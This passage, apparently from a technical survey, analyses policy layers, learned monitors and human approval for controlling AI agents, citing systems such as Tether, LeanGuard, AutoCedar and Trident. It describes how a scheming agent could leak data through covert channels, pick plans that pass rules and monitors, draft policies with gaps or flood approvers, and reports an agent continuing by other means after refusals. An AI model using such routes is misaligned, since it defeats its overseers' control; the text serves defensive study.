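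Ordinary code can prevent some false statements. If the program around the model copies the amount due from the billing database into a fixed sentence, the model can't misstate it there. This works for facts that a database holds, but not for a diagnosis or for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. Baracaldo notes that researchers are still working out what sycophancy is, and that no deterministic mechanism prevents it. She links it to cases where conversations with a model fed delusions that led users to endanger themselves or others.

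### Activity that the layer cannot see or interpret

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. This is hard because programs can communicate through covert channels, which are channels that nobody built for communication. An agent's choice among permitted actions can be a covert channel, as in the example of the two documentation pages.

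A policy layer can't block a covert message the way it blocks an upload, because every action that conveys the message is permitted and may be necessary for the work. It can only limit how much the actions convey, for example by allowing fewer visible actions or making them more uniform. Such limits protect large collections of data much better than short secrets. If each visible choice conveys three bits, sending 10,000 ten-digit telephone numbers takes about 111,000 choices. At 500 choices a day, that would take more than seven months, while sending a password would take less than an hour.

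Other activity is visible but hard to interpret, and there a layer has better options. Tether shows the range:

| Activity | What Tether can observe | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A process that continues in the background | That a command started it | Refuse it or ask the user |
| A database query | A connection to the database, or access to its files | Refuse it or ask the user |
| An encrypted web request | The destination, but usually not the contents | Allow only listed destinations |
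| A covert message | Only permitted actions | Limit how much they can convey |

Tether stops tracing a command when its foreground part ends, so it can't follow what a background process does later. It also doesn't model how data moves between database tables. But it can detect when a command is about to use either channel, and a policy can block the whole channel. Tether can still apply its labels to encrypted requests, because the labels depend on what the sending process has read, not on the message's contents.

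Blocking a whole channel is safe but crude. LeanGuard similarly blocks any tool call whose effect it can't determine. On DTap, it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason. Nearly half were general shell commands, and 2,323 of the 5,792 came from harmless tasks.

Sistla and colleagues estimated how often each problem arises in the two benchmarks on which they compared Tether with Auto Mode. Tether's perfect score there covers only runs in which it can model every action. For the other runs, they tested a stricter policy that blocks background processes and databases completely:

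| | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that require inspecting content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Runs that the stricter policy can intercept | 36.3% | 71.5% |

It isn't entirely clear which runs these percentages are based on. The results read as shares of each benchmark's runs, but Sistla and colleagues say the analysis covers the "remaining trajectories" that can be faithfully replayed. The percentages are therefore most likely shares of the replayable runs outside the 417 and 1,517 that Tether can model fully.

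Arithmetic supports this reading. The two LinuxArena figures add up to 93.6%. If both were shares of all replayable runs, the 1,517 modelled runs would make up at most 6.4% of them. There would then be at least 23,700 replayable runs, or roughly 70 for each of the benchmark's main tasks, which seems unlikely. Sistla and colleagues give no counts, so the question remains open.

The 28.2% and 22.1% figures show that semantic cases are common in realistic software work. On either reading, though, they are not the shares of attacks that Tether misses, because the analysis doesn't separate attacks from harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can handle the semantic cases, however much its tracing improves, but they expect better tracing and a model of database queries to let Tether handle many of the intercepted runs.

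Until then, the stricter policy could interrupt a lot of ordinary work. LinuxArena simulates live services, and maintaining a live service often involves a database. Tether's false-positive rate of 4.7% doesn't measure these interruptions, because it comes from runs that used neither databases nor background processes. Asking the user each time would avoid some of the refusals but would mean many more questions.

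The most dangerous channels are those nobody has listed, because developers have to know a channel exists to block it, even though they don't have to understand it.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

LeanGuard's trial on customer-service tasks gives a rough idea of how much a written policy leaves out. To look for breaches that its 45 rules don't cover, Sankar and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, flag conversations in which an executed call broke the simulated company's full policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard (131 of 1,346) and 5.6% with it (75 of 1,346). It flagged 6.5% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, but the difference from 5.6% could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

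The 5.6% is not LeanGuard's miss rate, because the judging model made mistakes of its own. The 75 conversations contained 85 flagged calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed:

| What the judging model objected to | Flagged calls | Did LeanGuard have a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent, although LeanGuard had a confirmation on record | 33 | Yes |
| A breach that facts unavailable to the judging model ruled out | 15 | Yes |
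| A transfer to a human agent | 12 | No |
| Missing consent for an action that needs no confirmation under LeanGuard's rules | 11 | No |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 9 | No |
| Other behaviour | 3 | No |
| A call that only read data | 2 | Not applicable |

Thirty-five of the calls fell outside the written rules. Nine of these were probably not breaches, because the companies' policies don't regulate the order in which an agent handles requests. The other 26 occurred in at most 25 conversations, or about 1.9% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the judging model may have missed breaches. It was also one of the five models tested, so it graded some of its own conversations.

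Some of the 33 disputes about recorded consent may also have been real breaches. In the experiment, a separate model call simulated the confirmation screen. When Sankar and colleagues examined the flagged conversations from the version with explanations, they found a few incorrect confirmations, including one that omitted the customer's limit on a payment.

The same examination found several requirements without a rule, and rules would be easier to add for some than for others. The telephone company limits how much extra data a customer can buy in total, which a policy layer could enforce by keeping a running total. The shop's agent should collect all the items a customer wants to exchange before making the exchange. Only the customer knows whether the list is complete, but a rule could make the agent ask. The agents also sometimes transferred customers to a human too early. To recognise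 that, the layer would have to know whether the agent could still have solved the problem, which no database records.

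## Writing a policy that is both correct and usable

A missing rule is only worth adding if it matches what its owner wants, because a deterministic policy layer enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. A policy is too loose if it allows actions the owner doesn't want, and too strict if it blocks actions the owner wants to allow. The maintenance agent's policy could be both. It might treat the company's approval of one exact build as covering any build from the repository, and also refuse every web request once the agent has read a customer record.

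When a policy is too strict, people may loosen it to get their work done, and it can end up too loose. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe this in commercial agents, where permissions accumulate each time a user clicks "always allow". Only two of the 21 production systems they studied offered any way to narrow those permissions. They also trace Replit's database deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

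### The cost of a read-only policy

Sankar and colleagues measured the cost of a very strict policy when they tested LeanGuard on DTap, the benchmark of attacks in simulated workplaces. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data, but they had no permission to change anything. LeanGuard can allow changes after an approval, but the researchers issued none in this trial. The table shows how often agents completed ordinary tasks, and how often attacks succeeded when the harmful instruction went directly to the agent:

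| Setting | Ordinary tasks, without LeanGuard | Ordinary tasks, with LeanGuard | Direct attacks, without | Direct attacks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
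| File system | 22.2% | 3.0% | – | – |
| All | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The policy also reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 22.3% to 3.8%. These rates leave out runs that the benchmark couldn't score, about 10% of runs without LeanGuard and 14% with it.

Telecom lost nothing overall because the policy happened to suit its work. Its ordinary tasks rarely require the agent to change a record, while most of the attacks needed a call that the policy refused. Fifteen telecom runs that succeeded without LeanGuard failed with it because they needed to change a record, but about as many others failed without it and succeeded with it.

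In travel, finance and legal work, the policy blocked every direct attack and every ordinary task, just as switching off the agent would have done. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the zero attack success rates as an upper limit on the protection a usable policy could give. Such a policy would have to allow some bookings and trades, and an attacker could try to misuse those permissions.

Across all settings, 1,918 ordinary runs succeeded without LeanGuard but failed with it. In 992 of them, LeanGuard first intervened by refusing to register a patient, and most later steps then failed because the patient didn't exist. Another 810 needed some other unauthorised change, such as a booking, a trade or an email. A well-chosen permission to register patients might have allowed many of the medical runs to succeed. The others need a policy that can separate the bookings a customer wants from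 the ones an attacker wants, which is much harder to write.

### Who writes the rules

The person who knows what an agent should be allowed to do is often not the person who can write an enforceable rule. Wang and colleagues compared how 13 academic designs and a range of commercial products let people write policies. They count 14 of the 21 production systems as offering this, although their table lists 14 mechanisms from only 11 products. End users, the people who give the agent its tasks, can write rules through four of the 14:

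- instruction files in Claude Code
- rules files in the code editor Cursor
- a list of blocked commands in Claude Code
- permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent

The instruction and rules files contain ordinary prose, which the model receives only as part of its prompt. Developers usually write configuration files or program code instead, and a deterministic engine or ordinary code applies most of their rules before a tool call runs.

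Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. Their own classification is slightly more favorable, because blocked commands and permission flags do reach a deterministic engine. How a rule is expressed seems to matter more than the role of the person who writes it. A user can block a command by naming it, but if the user writes "don't share anything confidential with suppliers", the sentence becomes a prompt. None of the 13 academic designs relies on end users to write the rules.

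In the maintenance company, an account manager may know which suppliers can see which customer records, but only a developer can write the rule in Cedar. The developer may misunderstand the manager, who can't read the rule to catch the mistake. A language model could translate between them, but Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose model-written rules had a recall of 70.96%. They take this to mean that nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing.

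### When a model drafts the policy

Missing constraints are worse if the drafting model is scheming, because it can choose which ones to leave out. Three recent systems limit what a drafting model can do, though none was designed for a scheming one. *Trident* has a separate model write each task's policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a model translate written requirements into Cedar and uses software to check the result. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft a lasting policy from tool descriptions and records of ordinary tasks and attacks.

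| System | Software checks the draft against | Who reviews the draft |
|---|---|---|
| *Trident* | The administrator's handwritten root policy | Nobody at the start of a task |
| AutoCedar | Limits computed from small statements that a reviewer approved | A person or another model reviews the statements |
| ActGov | Safety assertions fixed in advance | An administrator confirms the rules |

#### Isolation in Trident

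*Trident*'s policy-writing model receives the user's request, the root policy and the tool descriptions. It never receives tool results, the planner's proposals or the monitor's refusals, so instructions planted in tool results can't cause it to widen the policy. A comparison with Progent, a system whose model revises the policy after reading tool results, suggests that this isolation reduces successful attacks. On the benchmark ReplanInject, with every request approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent, depending on the model, and at most 4.8% succeeded against *Trident*. The systems also differ in other ways, so isolation may not explain the whole gap.

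Isolation doesn't help if the drafting model already has a hidden goal, because the goal doesn't arrive through the tool results. The model could return a task policy as broad as the root policy, and the monitor would accept it. Only the root policy, which a person wrote, would still limit the agent. In the caterer's email example, the root policy would let the agent share the attendee list with the whole company.

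#### Floors and ceilings in AutoCedar

Before the model writes a policy, AutoCedar establishes what the policy must enforce. In one example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app should refuse every request that the requirements document doesn't describe. The model turns each requirement into a short condition, such as "the track is not under embargo", and a reviewer approves or rejects each condition.

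From the approved conditions, ordinary code computes floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If L is the set of requests in the floors, U the set within the ceilings and P the set the policy allows, the policy passes when:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The floors catch a policy that is too strict, and the ceilings catch one that is too loose. Because the musician's document rules out all other requests, L and U are the same for downloads, so only one set of permitted downloads is acceptable. When the developers removed the embargo rule from a finished policy, the checker returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. After such a failure, AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten the policy, and the model revises it but cannot change the target.

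Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, against 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies all met their targets, but the targets were wrong. In 17 of these cases, the floors required access that the correct policy refuses, so most of AutoCedar's wrong policies erred in the dangerous direction, by allowing too much.

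A scheming model can't make the final policy exceed an approved ceiling, but it also drafts the conditions that determine the ceiling, so the protection depends on a reviewer noticing a subtly wrong condition. If the reviewer is a similar model, it may share the drafter's goals or miss the same errors. The published evaluation did not test review by people.

The model can also bypass the reviewer, because AutoCedar builds ceilings only for actions that the requirements mention. Suppose the maintenance company's existing software includes an email tool, but the requirements cover only files and deployments. The model could add a rule permitting any email, and no ceiling would reject it. The company could prevent this by adding its own Cedar rule forbidding every action the requirements don't mention, since a forbid overrides any permit.

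#### Administrator review in ActGov

ActGov describes each tool call through a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The solver Z3 then searches for a combination of facts under which the drafted policy would break a safety assertion. If it finds one, the model revises the policy. After the last revision, an administrator reviews the rules.

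A scheming model couldn't get a policy that breaks an assertion past Z3, but it could leave a gap that no assertion covers and hope the administrator overlooks it. A language model also fills in some of the facts while the agent works, including where arguments came from. If that model misreports them, a verified policy gives the wrong verdict.

The model-drafted policies were safe against the attacks tested but often too strict. Zhang and colleagues tested them on AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing, open-ended tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks, and 8.6% of attacks succeeded. With a policy that people had reviewed, it completed 60.0% of tasks. Without human review, it completed 53.3% with the best model's policy and only about 30% with policies from two other models. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with any of these policies. The higher completion rate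 with the reviewed policy can't be attributed to human review alone, because that policy also came from a different model, with more training examples and more rounds of revision.

A policy can also become too strict when the work changes. When Zhang and colleagues took a policy developed on AgentDojo's tasks and applied it to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks instead of 60.0%. A company that gives its agent new tools but keeps its old policy could get a similar result, and its staff would have good reason to loosen the rules in a hurry.

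None of these trials included a scheming model as the drafter. In theory, the safest arrangement is a short, human-written policy that the model's draft cannot override, like *Trident*'s root policy. Tether's policy language supports this too. One policy can "require" another, and Sistla and colleagues proved that if the required policy denies an action, no rule in the larger policy can permit it. A security team could write the required policy by hand and let a model draft the rest.

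### Checking the rules against a simpler statement

Some policies have to be long. Tether's experimental policy has 24 rules and many lists of permitted hosts and exempt files. Seven rules protect secrets, six protect system files, ten restrict what leaves the machine and one limits administrator rights. Sistla and colleagues compare the difficulty of writing it to that of writing policies for SELinux, a system of mandatory access rules for Linux. Practical SELinux policies took about five years to develop. The team shortened the process for Tether by having a language model revise the rules until the policy satisfied the seven proved properties, which they call invariants.

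The invariant about data leaving the machine is much simpler than the ten rules behind it. Let o be a piece of data present at the start and h a host that it reaches. Then:

- if o was labelled Secret, h must be local
- if o was labelled Sensitive, h must be local or one of the application's listed services

A manager can read these two lines and decide whether they express what the company wants. The lines can also expose an error in the rules. Suppose the policy restricts uploads of Sensitive files but does not cover text sent from the agent's memory. The agent could read a Sensitive file and send its contents to an outside host without uploading a file. The upload rule looks correct on its own, but the invariant is false, so no valid proof exists, and a search can return the two steps as a counterexample.

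The invariant also tests Tether's labels, because it defines the data's path by the actions that move it, without using the labels. If Tether's rules for updating labels wrongly removed the label from a secret during a file operation, and the policy then let the secret out, the proof would fail. An invariant requiring only that nothing labelled Secret leaves would still hold, because the escaping data would no longer have the label.

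However, a policy that refuses every action satisfies all seven invariants, because they state only what must never happen. AutoCedar's floors specify what the agent must be able to do, and Sistla and colleagues relied on tests with harmless runs to check this. LeanGuard's proofs have the same limitation as the invariants, since they also hold for its overly strict rule about shop orders.

### Proved policies that miss the point

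A proof also assumes that its starting facts are correct. If nobody labelled a spreadsheet of exported customer records and Tether's default label is Public, the agent can upload the file without violating the invariant, because the data was never labelled Secret. The owner therefore has to check the labels and the list of services as well as the two lines of the invariant.

Errors in the vocabulary are harder to notice. In the album example, a model could record each user's role as text and translate "band members may download any track" as "the user's role is band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. A better vocabulary links each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect the wrong reading, because every floor, ceiling and rule uses the same vocabulary. The maintenance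 company could make the same mistake with "a person has approved the build" if its records treat every account as a person and the agent has its own account.

Concrete cases can reveal such a mistake because people can describe them without using the policy's vocabulary. Vatsa and colleagues derived 316 requests and their correct answers from annotated requirements for a hospital system, a university and a conference, without looking at the policies under test. They then translated each request into the vocabulary of each policy. The policies that a model wrote directly could express 253 of the requests but decided only 109 of those correctly, largely because their broad rules ignored distinctions in the requirements. AutoCedar's policies could express 270 and decided 268 of those correctly. The maintenance company could ask the account manager whether a particular supplier may see a particular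 record, and compare the answer with the policy's decision. The manager can answer such questions without reading Cedar, although a few dozen of them prove nothing about other cases.

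## Combining deterministic checks with learned monitors and human approval

Even a policy that matches its owner's wishes can't assess what a permitted action means. For example, it could allow a plausible repair that leaves customers logged in. Developers therefore combine the policy layer with learned monitors and human approval. The layer limits what the agent can do. Within those limits, the monitor assesses whether an action makes sense for the task, and people decide the cases passed to them.

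In the maintenance company, the policy layer would by itself block any attempt to send out customer data or deploy an untested build. A learned monitor would check the code changes that the rules permit and flag, for example, an invoicing fix that also changed the log-in code. A person would then read the changes and any warnings before approving the build.

### Google's hybrid approach

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends combining deterministic checks with learned monitors and human approval. A deterministic "policy engine" outside the model intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In the paper's example, the engine blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user about those between $100 and $500. An agent could avoid the question by splitting a purchase into parts under $100, so the rule would also need a running total.

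Google adds learned defences because fixed rules lack context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user requested, or a leak. A model can use the request and the content to flag a risky plan for review or trigger stricter rules. But models can fail unpredictably, so Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Díaz and Olive's abstract calls the approach an "aspirational framework", but Google has since built versions of it into products.

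*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Chrome combines a critic model, website limits and human approval to control its browser agent. The critic, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. The browser also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. The user has to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same combination.

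Google's service for companies makes the order of the checks explicit. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, an outgoing call passes through these steps:

1. The gateway checks whether an access rule lets this agent contact this destination. By default, none does.
2. It looks up the destination in a registry of approved tools and services. An unregistered destination needs its own access rule.
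3. If the company has configured them, learned checks examine the call for planted instructions, leaks and breaches of rules written in plain language.
4. The gateway forwards the call only if every check has passed.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a language model that compares each proposed call with the plain-language rules and, by default, with the user's request. One sample rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, a limit that a company would do better to put in its deterministic layer. The learned check is more useful for a rule such as "don't open a customer's credit report unless the task requires it". The check also reads the conversation history, which gives a scheming agent more opportunity to influence the verdict than Chrome's critic does.

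### A monitor that can only refuse

In Google Cloud's gateway, a learned check can block a call that the access rules permit, but it can't permit a call that they block. This restriction keeps the monitor out of the trusted computing base for whatever the rules guarantee. A company can preserve it when it adds human approval:

run(a) ⇔ ¬F(a) ∧ [(P(a) ∧ M(a)) ∨ H(a)]

Here, F(a) means that a hard rule forbids call a, P(a) that the rules permit it without human approval, M(a) that the monitor doesn't flag it, and H(a) that a person has approved this exact call. A person can overrule the monitor, which is useful because monitors raise false alarms, but nobody can overrule a hard rule while the agent is working.

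Suppose the company has proved that customer data stays inside as long as no forbidden call runs. If the monitor can only block calls that the policy permits, the proof still holds when the monitor is broken, shares the agent's hidden goals or approves everything. At worst, the monitor lets all permitted calls through, as if it weren't there, or stops the agent's work by blocking every call. If the monitor could also lift a hard denial, an agent could run a forbidden call just by fooling the monitor.

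Tether's policy language can make this distinction less clear. Its "require" clause adds restrictions that no other rule can lift, while its "grant" clause can permit actions that no local rule mentions. A company could use either clause to add a learned monitor. A required monitor could only refuse actions, but a granted one could approve actions that the policy would otherwise refuse by default. The guarantee would then cover only actions that explicit rules or required policies deny.

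Three details need care even if the monitor can only refuse actions. First, the layer must not record an action as completed until it has run. Suppose a rule permits deleting old data only after a backup. If the layer records the backup as soon as the rules permit it, and the monitor then refuses it, the agent could delete data that nobody has backed up. Second, the company has to decide what happens if the monitor returns no result. A prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asks the user whenever its classifier fails, returns invalid output or has low confidence. Third, a monitor that runs only after the rules have passed a call never receives the calls they refused. An attempt to upload the customer file is strong evidence that something is wrong, so the company should send such refusals to the monitor and to a person.

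### Classifiers that supply facts

A learned component has more power if the rules rely on its output, as FORGE permits and Sistla and colleagues propose for Tether. The effect of a mistake depends on where the classifier's answer appears in the policy:

| Rule | What can happen if the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|
| Deny external messages that carry labelled secrets | Nothing, because the rule uses no classifier |
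| An additional rule: deny external messages that the classifier considers confidential | Unlabelled confidential text may leave, but labelled secrets stay inside |
| An exception to the original rule: allow the message if the classifier considers it harmless | Labelled secrets may leave |

The additional rule follows the refuse-only principle. Palumbo and colleagues give every denial in FORGE priority over every permission, so a classifier in such a rule can't weaken the other denials. The exception, however, makes the original guarantee depend on the classifier.

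Adding facts can weaken a policy less visibly. In Tether, deleting a file resets its labels to the least restrictive level. If a classifier wrongly reported that the agent had deleted the customer file, Tether would remove the Secret label from a file that still existed. A company that adds a classifier to Tether should let the classifier trigger refusals or raise labels, but never lower them.

Chrome also relies on a model's judgement. The browser enforces the set of permitted websites, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant enough to join it, so a mistake by the critic can give the agent access to an irrelevant site. Confirmations before purchases and messages also depend on a model's judgement. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and that Google is still improving the accuracy of this step. If the browser fails to recognise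 a payment page, the user may never be asked to confirm. The fixed list of sensitive sites avoids this problem, but only for the sites it contains.

Classifiers are easier to supervise if they run before the agent starts. The prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* classifies each tool once, using its name, description and input format, and stores the result. Fixed rules then use the stored labels to allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The maintenance company could check the labels of its five tools by hand. However, the classifier doesn't see the arguments of individual calls, so it labels a web request the same way whether the agent is fetching documentation or sending out customer data.

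### An agent that chooses its plans

Rules and monitors together can look very effective until the agent adapts to them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 100 harmful plans, 75 of which break a rule, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful plans of any kind. If agents try each plan once:

- the monitor alone misses 100 × 0.1 = 10 plans
- the rules stop 75 plans, and the monitor misses 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 of the rest

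The share of attempts that succeed is (1 − b) × (1 − c), where b is the share that break a rule and c is the share of the rest that the monitor catches. The company influences b by writing rules, but a scheming model that knows the rules can reduce b to zero by using only plans that break none of them. If the monitor catches 90% of these attempts, 10 out of 100 succeed. The number may be higher, because the model would also prefer plans that the monitor tends to miss.

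The rules still help because they remove options from the agent. To see how much, suppose that 5 of the 100 plans would each cost the company $20 million and the other 95 would each cost $100,000. One policy forbids 75 of the cheaper plans, while another forbids only the 5 expensive ones. The monitor still catches 90% of whatever the rules permit:

| Policy | Plans that succeed if agents try each once | Average loss per attempt, random plan | Average loss per attempt, worst permitted plan |
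|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 | $109,500 | $2,000,000 |
| Forbids 75 cheaper plans | 2.5 | $102,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Forbids 5 expensive plans | 9.5 | $9,500 | $10,000 |

The policy with 75 forbidden plans would score much better on a benchmark that counts successful attacks. But it doesn't reduce the average loss from an agent that picks the most damaging plan available, whereas the other policy reduces that loss by a factor of 200. A company should therefore choose its hard rules by the severity of the harm they exclude. The maintenance company would start with rules against leaking customer data and deleting its production database, and leave minor coding faults to tests and the monitor.

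### Approvals that cover one exact call

Human approval protects the company only if the call that runs is the one the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the two differ. *Trident* and LeanGuard prevent this by showing the approver the actual call instead of the agent's description, and by making each approval valid for a single use of that exact call. Sankar and colleagues attach a "state revision" to each approval, a fingerprint of the data the decision depends on, so that the approval lapses if those data change. A person can also revoke an approval before the agent uses it. LeanGuard's proof covers the check that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation. If a customer writes "fine, but no more than $50", something has to interpret the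 sentence. Having the customer confirm with a button on a screen that the agent can't alter avoids this problem.

In *Trident*, nobody can approve a call outside the root policy, and the monitor checks each approved call against that policy again just before it runs. The planner learns only whether the call succeeded, not what the user commented or how long the review took. This gives a scheming planner less information about what the approver tends to accept.

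In the released version of FIDES, by contrast, an approval lets a call run even though it fails the policy. *Trident* compares the two systems on its benchmark ReplanInject, granting every approval request automatically. Under these conditions, 6.5% of attacks on FIDES succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 6.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.1% and none without approvals. The rates for *Trident* were 4.1% and 3.4%. Careless approval is therefore still unsafe under a root policy, but the policy limits the damage to actions that the administrator was prepared to permit.

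Even seeing the exact call may not give the approver enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the script contains. One possible remedy is Tether's design, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system before accepting the changes. It could show the approver which files the command changed and which addresses it tried to contact. The approver may also need to know what the agent did earlier, because a web request looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the agent has just read the customer file. *Trident*'s approval screen would need secrecy labels to show this.

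### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests carefully when they receive too many. Wang and colleagues report that 15 of 21 production systems ask for approval while the agent works, and that a single coding request in Claude Code can lead to dozens of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that a person judged each action to be safe.

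*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompts didn't tell users enough to make an informed decision. Because these figures cover only reported problems, they don't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

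*Trident*'s results suggest how rare harmful requests might be. On ReplanInject, its monitor asked for about one approval per attacked run, and the attacker's call appeared in a request in only 6.7% of those runs. If a reviewer wrongly approved one in ten of these calls, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But this figure is calculated from recorded runs, without real users. If only one run in 1,000 were under attack and the other rates stayed the same, about one request in 15,000 would be harmful, and a reviewer seems unlikely to still catch nine out of ten.

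A scheming agent could make matters worse by first asking for approval of many harmless actions, or by waiting until the user is busy. *Trident* tested planted text designed to flood the user with requests, and the number of requests didn't increase. That test doesn't cover a planner that itself tries to flood the user. A limit on requests per task would help, provided that the agent stops at the limit rather than continuing without approval.

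Deterministic rules can reserve human review for the decisions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system applies its deny rules first, then approves low-risk actions automatically, and sends only the remainder to a person. Suppose the maintenance agent makes 200 calls a day and a careful review of each takes two minutes. Reviewing every call would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If rules settle 190 of them, reviewing the other 10 would take 20 minutes.

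A learned monitor can also reduce the number of approval requests by approving calls in a person's place. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a language model that reviews actions is often the only alternative to user approval that commercial agents offer, and users may have little or no control over it. Letting a monitor approve actions is reasonable when the company can easily undo them. For a deployment or a large payment, the monitor's decision would replace the person's, and the monitor may share some of the agent's blind spots. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action is reversible and requiring additional confirmation when it isn't.

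Refusing a request may not settle the matter either. One person interviewed for that study had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. A refusal, like a sound approval, covers only one call, so if the maintenance company's approver keeps refusing to let the agent send data to a certain website, someone should add a rule that forbids it.
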